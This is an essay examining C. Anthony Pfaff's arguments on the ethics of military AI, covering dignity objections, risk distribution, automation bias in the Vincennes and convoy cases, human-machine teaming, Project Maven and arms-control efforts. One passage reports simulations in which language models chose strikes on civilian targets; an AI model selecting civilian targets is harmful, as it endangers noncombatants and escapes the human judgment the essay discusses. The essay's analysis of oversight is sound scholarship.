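Pfaff accepts that his conditions will not eliminate unaccountable mistakes, but he denies that AI weapons are wrong in themselves. He argues that a state owes the people who fight for it every advantage and as little risk as possible, so a ban that puts them in more danger is "its own kind of moral failure". Filler makes a similar point about civilians. A commander who refuses a more discriminating AI system to avoid moral risk may be accepting deaths that the system would have prevented.

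Pfaff relies too heavily on the duty to soldiers here. Nerve gas might also save some soldiers' lives, yet he agrees that a state may not use it. If AI weapons were wrong in themselves, their advantages would not make them permissible either. The duty is therefore a good reason to use them only if other arguments have already shown that they are not wrong in themselves. Pfaff partly recognizes this when he says the argument does not fully establish that AI weapons are permissible.

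### Killing as a relation between persons

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, calls the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", because no tradition of war gives combatants a right to a dignified death. Pfaff thinks this misses the point, because the objection concerns what people owe one another when they kill, and killing someone painlessly could still violate that obligation.

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), bases the objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at the other as a person. Soldiers who ask whether someone is a civilian acknowledge that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a weapon selects the target, nobody seems to have decided whether that person should live or die, even if the weapon never selects the wrong target.

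Pfaff compares this to a court. A machine might take in more evidence than a human judge, but it cannot put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. Defendants can also persuade a human judge to consider something that nobody thought relevant beforehand, which leaves room for mercy. Soldiers can also show mercy by sparing someone they are permitted to kill. Pfaff suggests that a machine might learn to recognize reasons to harm someone but still would not consider reasons against it.

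*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) reviews several other arguments that autonomous weapons offend human dignity. In one of them, Christof Heyns argues that the target becomes an object to be destroyed and cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. He adds that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose some dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. Sharkey sees strong reasons for a ban but concludes that it should not rest on dignity alone, since the concept is ambiguous and other weapons offend against it too.

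Pfaff replies that the relation still holds when a human decides to kill, even on a machine's recommendation. He adds that combatants rarely encounter each other. An Islamic State fighter would not know whether a human or a machine process had sent the bomb that struck him. Pfaff finds the case of civilians harder and admits that it seems wrong to leave their lives to a machine, even if its judgment is correct. He proposes that a state should not use autonomous weapons in enemy territory if it would not use them in its own. But he thinks a state might reasonably use them at home in wartime because they are less lethal.

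Sparrow's own position is more qualified than the one Pfaff answers. Sparrow notes that an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably does not know whom it will kill, and that a mine kills whoever sets it off. If using those weapons is compatible with respect for the people they kill, using an autonomous weapon may be too.

Sparrow therefore relies on shared conventions. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as an expression of contempt. He cites an opinion survey as evidence that most people already see sending a robot to kill as contemptuous too. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons as "evil in themselves", though he admits relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like.

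Pfaff does not address this second argument. Its clear weakness is that public feeling may change as people get used to the weapons, and the wrong would then seem to disappear. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that there is no moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones.

### Precision as a form of respect

Pfaff's last reply uses Applbaum's principle, which he also used to defend the Gulf War drug waiver. If AI systems are more precise than people and do not kill because of rage, revenge or fatigue, using them puts nobody at greater risk. A state that uses them therefore acts for the sake of everyone who might be harmed. Pfaff counts this as respect, even if the machine breaks the relation Sparrow describes.

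An invented example shows why the word "nobody" matters. Suppose a state plans to attack fighters in a village of 1,000 civilians. Human crews would kill 10 villagers, and an autonomous weapon would kill 5. If the risk is spread evenly, using the autonomous weapon cuts each villager's chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so every villager has a reason to prefer it.

Now suppose that all the machine's errors fall on 100 villagers who resemble fighters in its data, perhaps young men who carry tools. Their risk is 5 percent, five times the risk they faced from human crews. The other 900 face no risk. The machine has halved the number of deaths, but it fails the condition that no one be worse off.

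Human errors can be uneven too. If the crews would also have killed only people from this group, its members' risk would have been 10 percent, and the machine would halve it. A state that relies on Pfaff's argument therefore has to know who the crews and the machine would each kill by mistake, as well as how many.

A defender of the argument could say everyone's risk is 0.5 percent as long as nobody knows who will resemble a fighter. Pfaff relied on similar uncertainty in the Gulf War case. The reply is less convincing here because developers can test which people their system tends to misidentify. If they have not tested this, their ignorance does not make the risk fair.

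Sparrow also rejects the comparison with human crews, arguing that an army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. This objection is weaker when the deaths are honest mistakes, which careful soldiers also make. Sparrow adds that if civilians say they prefer the machine, their consent is coerced, because the alternative is an attack by human troops. Villagers may be safer than they would be with human crews but still much worse off than if nobody attacked. Greater precision can therefore count in a weapon's favor only when the attack itself is justified.

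### Whether weapons and advisory software belong together

Pfaff uses "AI systems" for both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, and defends them largely together. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. For a weapon that selects its final target within narrow limits set by people, they think the main worries are reliability and predictability. They mention a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed.

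A different worry is that target-recommendation software may let its users hand over the decision about who should die, even if a human formally approves every strike. Wood and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press interviews with intelligence analysts, ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat.

Wood describes this as a difference between extending one's will and offloading it. People who launch an autonomous weapon must first decide what it may attack, where and when, whereas people who receive a recommendation can approve it without making much of a decision. He concludes that advisory software can create the greater moral hazard, even though it cannot fire a weapon.

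This seriously challenges Pfaff's claim that people who act on a system's advice maintain respect for those affected. If Wood is right, some of these people are only pressing a button. Pfaff discusses people's tendency to trust machines too much, but treats it as a hazard to manage. His third condition is also weaker for advisory software, because an analyst who approves every recommendation has technically authorized every harmful action.

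However, Wood's distinction does not fully match the division between the two kinds of system. He accepts that advisory software can sometimes extend a person's will, and an autonomous weapon with a broad goal could leave much undecided at launch. It would be better to group systems by how much of the decision a person makes.

### Pfaff's seven recommendations

Pfaff concludes that the case for calling AI weapons wrong in themselves is on "shakier ground" than the case for permitting them. He recommends that the United States take seven measures:

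1. Work with other states that develop AI to update international law. Operators should have to justify their trust in a machine's output, use it only in conditions it was designed for, and stop it if those conditions change.
2. Set standards for holding acquisition officials, programmers, designers and manufacturers responsible for violations. Designers should build in the laws of war much as they might build a safety device into a rifle.
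3. Keep the threshold for use reasonably high. States should use these systems only in response to aggression, with steps to avoid escalation and a high probability of success.
4. Specify conditions of use for each kind of human-machine relationship, and update them as the technology changes.
5. Regulate proliferation, with a strong presumption against supplying states that have a poor record of following the rules of war.
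6. Preserve soldiers' identity and address desensitization and trauma, for example by rotating operators through assignments that expose them to danger.
7. Explain the ethical principles for using AI to the public, the media and Congress.

Pfaff explicitly mentions acquisition officials only in the second measure. The first, third and fifth depend on other states, but he begins the article by saying that America's adversaries do not share these ethical concerns. He gives this as a reason the Department of Defense has "little choice" but to develop AI systems, and does not explain why the same adversaries would agree to limit their own.

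## Do Pfaff's safeguards work in practice?

Pfaff's conditions for controlling AI weapons depend on people checking the machine's output. In the PRISM article, he admits that people often accept the output unchecked, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He thinks combat makes it worse, because soldiers have little time, cannot see how the machine produced its recommendations, and can escape some of the blame by following them. He supports this with the convoy software in Iraq and the shooting down of an airliner in 1988.

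### The convoy software and the USS Vincennes

The convoy software came to rate a dangerous road as safe because convoys had stopped using it. Suppose convoys make 100 trips on a road, suffer 20 attacks and then stay away. Recent attacks fall to zero, but so do recent trips, so the risk per trip is unknown, not zero. Someone who remembered the road's reputation could have caught the mistake.

Pfaff does not say whether anyone in the convoy knew the road's history or questioned the advice. The case shows that the software deserved less trust than it got, but not why the soldiers trusted it. Pfaff's only source for the case is a chapter by Colonel James Boggess, through which he also cites a Korean study. That study found that the quality of a decision-support system's information had no significant effect on its uptake. Pressure from the institution and support from senior managers mattered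 more. But a headquarters can adopt a system that its users privately doubt, so uptake does not necessarily show trust.

The second case is better documented. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. In Pfaff's account, the ship's Aegis combat system registered the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The flight path and radio signals suggested a civilian aircraft, but the crew trusted the computer and fired.

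The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts this, finding that a crew member identified the airliner as an F-14. Aircraft answer a ship's radio queries with coded signals, some of which only military aircraft use. The operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, but he left his signal reader pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He then picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The ship's command and decision system had recorded no such code for the airliner.

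The crew also got the altitude wrong. The system showed the airliner climbing throughout, but just before he fired, the captain heard that it was descending. The missile hit at about 13,500 feet, but the crew reported 7,800. The investigators thought an officer might have read out the range as the altitude. They concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

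The investigators put more weight on stress and on what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which an officer who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 unconsciously distorted later evidence to fit that belief. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but found no flight listed, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

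The military was judging its own crew and equipment, and it cleared both of fault. But this part of the account does not look like an attempt to protect the crew, because the recordings contradict what several of them remembered. The machine's design was not blameless either, and the chairman recommended that the large displays show directly whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same disaster. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, and they use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that is right. Their account also goes beyond the inquiry, since Aegis could not identify aircraft types. It had detected a signal that civilian aircraft use but that military aircraft can also send. The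 crew misread the computer rather than obeying or overruling it, so Pfaff's remedy of teaching operators when to doubt a machine would not obviously have helped.

### What the experiments found

Kahn and colleagues also provide some of the best recent evidence on automation bias among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

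The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the machine when it was wrong, and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026). This is encouraging for Pfaff, who wants operators to know enough to recognize bad output. But the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake. The public had also answered at least a year earlier, when people had less exposure to AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training made the difference.

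A second experiment found no automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. That fits Pfaff's call for explainable systems, although the explanation made people more willing to approve a strike rather than more critical of it.

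Neither experiment reproduces the workload of a wartime targeting staff. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Reviewing each of those 50 for ten minutes would take one person more than eight hours. Staffs may also be getting smaller, which makes AI systems attractive but leaves fewer people to notice their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system with 20 people, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

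A commander's check can also come too late if a process has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. A War on the Rocks article (2026) on what it calls the "triage trap" distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the machine's choice. Better training would not help when options have been removed this way, because operators cannot reconsider a target they never see. The article blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty.

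A similar dispute concerns Israel's Lavender system. Early reports said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack. If so, the important safeguard was the threshold commanders set in advance, and a diligent operator could have applied it correctly and still approved too many strikes.

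### Centaurs and minotaurs

Pfaff responds to concerns about automation bias by citing Paul Scharre, who expects the most successful military systems to be "centaurs", teams in which a human directs a machine. In the PRISM article, Pfaff gives the example of a defense system against rockets and mortars that creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. A human can also stop the system from hitting other aircraft that come too close.

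Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied to Scharre in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, a 2023 article in the War College's journal Parameters. A centaur has a human head and an animal's body, and a minotaur has the reverse. They argue that AI is improving faster at planning and analysis than robots are at moving through rough terrain or handling objects. They conclude that future teams are more likely to have a machine giving directions and humans carrying them out.

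One of Pfaff's own cases fits their description. The soldiers in the convoy drove a route that software had chosen. Their commanders kept formal authority because they could have refused the software's advice, but that authority may matter little if people rarely use it. Scharre's account fits better when a human sets the goal and a machine reacts to an incoming rocket. Which kind of team is more common probably depends on the task.

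Pfaff begins to address this problem in *Trusting AI* (2023), where he and his co-authors argue that almost everyone in the Army, not just a few specialists, needs some knowledge of AI and data. This extends his earlier demand that commanders and operators understand their machines.

By August 2026, Pfaff had come to think that a machine's reliability was the wrong focus. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check whether a vehicle was a tank. It works less well for software that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

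He also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose one machine errs in 10 percent of cases and its operator, who expects mistakes, catches nine in ten of them, so 1 percent of all cases go wrong. A better machine errs in only 2 percent of cases, but its operator trusts it and catches just one mistake in ten, so 1.8 percent of all cases go wrong.

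This complicates the conditions Pfaff set in 2020, because a machine's reliability may weaken the human supervision they require. A reliability standard can still apply to a weapon that works alone.

He uses "fit" instead, meaning how well people, software and procedures together suit the environment in which they operate. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph he published the same month, Pfaff (2026) proposes three kinds of measure. Representational fit concerns whether the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly, inferential fit whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations, and adaptive fit whether they revise those explanations as results come in.

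In Pfaff's example, soldiers do much more than approve the software's recommendation. The software flags armored vehicles that are too spread out for a defense and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, so they direct the software to look for radio signals and supply movements that would support either idea.

Fit is a better standard for the soldiers who misread Aegis or trusted the convoy software, since both failures involved people and machines together. It works less well as a moral standard. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses and notes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. An army can likewise learn from a failed maneuver, but it cannot treat bombing the wrong building as ordinary feedback. Some uses will therefore still need a limit on errors before anyone deploys the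 system.

Fit also doesn't settle who leads the team. Pfaff insists that commanders will keep making the judgments and taking the risks. But he also expects machines eventually to do most or all of the locating of the enemy and comparing of the two sides' strength, and he writes that AI will shape what people see and notice. Commanders would then still make the decisions, but they would base them on information that machines had largely assembled.

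### Does lower risk make war likelier?

The two articles differ in how much they emphasize the worry that safer weapons make leaders more willing to fight. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff warns that lower risk may lead states to neglect costlier but nonviolent options, "possibly violating the condition of last resort". In the PRISM article, he repeats the warning, partly in the same words, but adds that the worry may be overstated.

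Pfaff's evidence is the American drone campaigns of the previous decade. Drone strikes had increased, but they had not escalated into wider wars, and in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia the conflicts had begun before the drones arrived. This answers the fear that drones start wars, but it is a weaker answer to the fear in the TNSR article, because last resort applies to a decision to use force even within an existing conflict. If that decision had become easier, one would expect more frequent strikes, though they could also have increased because there were more militants to attack.

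Pfaff then proposes asking whether the United States would, and should, have acted without the technology. If so, using a more precise weapon is at least permissible. Otherwise, any use of force is probably impermissible. He concludes that the ease of the decision does not affect whether the force is justified.

The second half of this test overlooks cases in which lower risk justifies using force. If a state could stop a massacre only by losing many of its own soldiers, it might reasonably stay out, but be justified in intervening once drones removed most of the risk. Lower risk can therefore make some uses of force permissible, but it can also tempt leaders into uses that are not. Pfaff's call for strict oversight of decisions to use such weapons is sensible in either case.

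More recent work suggests that the danger may lie as much in how states fight as in whether they go to war. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy forces but do not require it to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity to attack more, and that AI removes this limit. Destruction could then be far greater even if every strike were lawful. One remedy they consider is to presume a strike unlawful if a decision-support system helped produce it and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed level. Shereshevsky says that this argument is theoretical, and that states might pursue widespread targeting even without AI.

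### Google, Maven and the war with Iran

Pfaff opens the PRISM article with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze intelligence and improve targeting. He feared that the military would lose expertise it needed because of ethical objections, and hoped that a clear account of its principles would help.

The companies did return to military work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI, much as Pfaff had cited China. Drinkall (2025) notes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that OpenAI and Meta also removed bans on military use, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI received Pentagon contracts in July 2025 for systems that could help with planning and targeting. Competition and contracts explain their return at least as well as ethical persuasion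 does.

Maven became central to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took, and Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. This shows how much faster a military can fight once it has decided to, but it is not evidence that the technology made the decision to go to war easier.

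One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault.

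If old intelligence was the main cause, the failure resembles the convoy case, in which software relied on outdated records. If officers ignored warnings, better software might have changed little. While the facts remain secret, the public can make little use of the standards of responsibility that Pfaff recommended.

The rules Pfaff hoped for have advanced more in writing than in practice. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-backed political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It calls for states to train personnel to understand these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias, which is close to what Pfaff recommended, but it is not binding.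 Kahn and colleagues report that a May 2025 draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also included a provision for states to detect and correct automation bias as far as possible. Pfaff recommended updating international law, but a draft creates no legal duties.

Acquisition officials could do more without waiting for a treaty. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three models selected civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. Newer models have since replaced these three, and none had been adapted for military use, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But the difference between the models supports Pfaff's view that some moral choices come at the time of purchase, because an official's choice of model may affect how much risk civilians bear.

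### Who has used the articles

It is hard to trace any of these developments to Pfaff's two articles. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes the TNSR article's claim that states must at least "take up the problem of disruptive technologies", even if they reject some of them. The quotation appears in a passage on limits to what armies may use, although Pfaff was also warning against ignoring a technology. AFCEA cites this one conclusion in passing and does not test the argument behind it.

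Pfaff has largely moved on from his two 2020 articles. His August 2026 commentary returns to automation bias and to how far commanders should trust a machine, but its notes cite neither.
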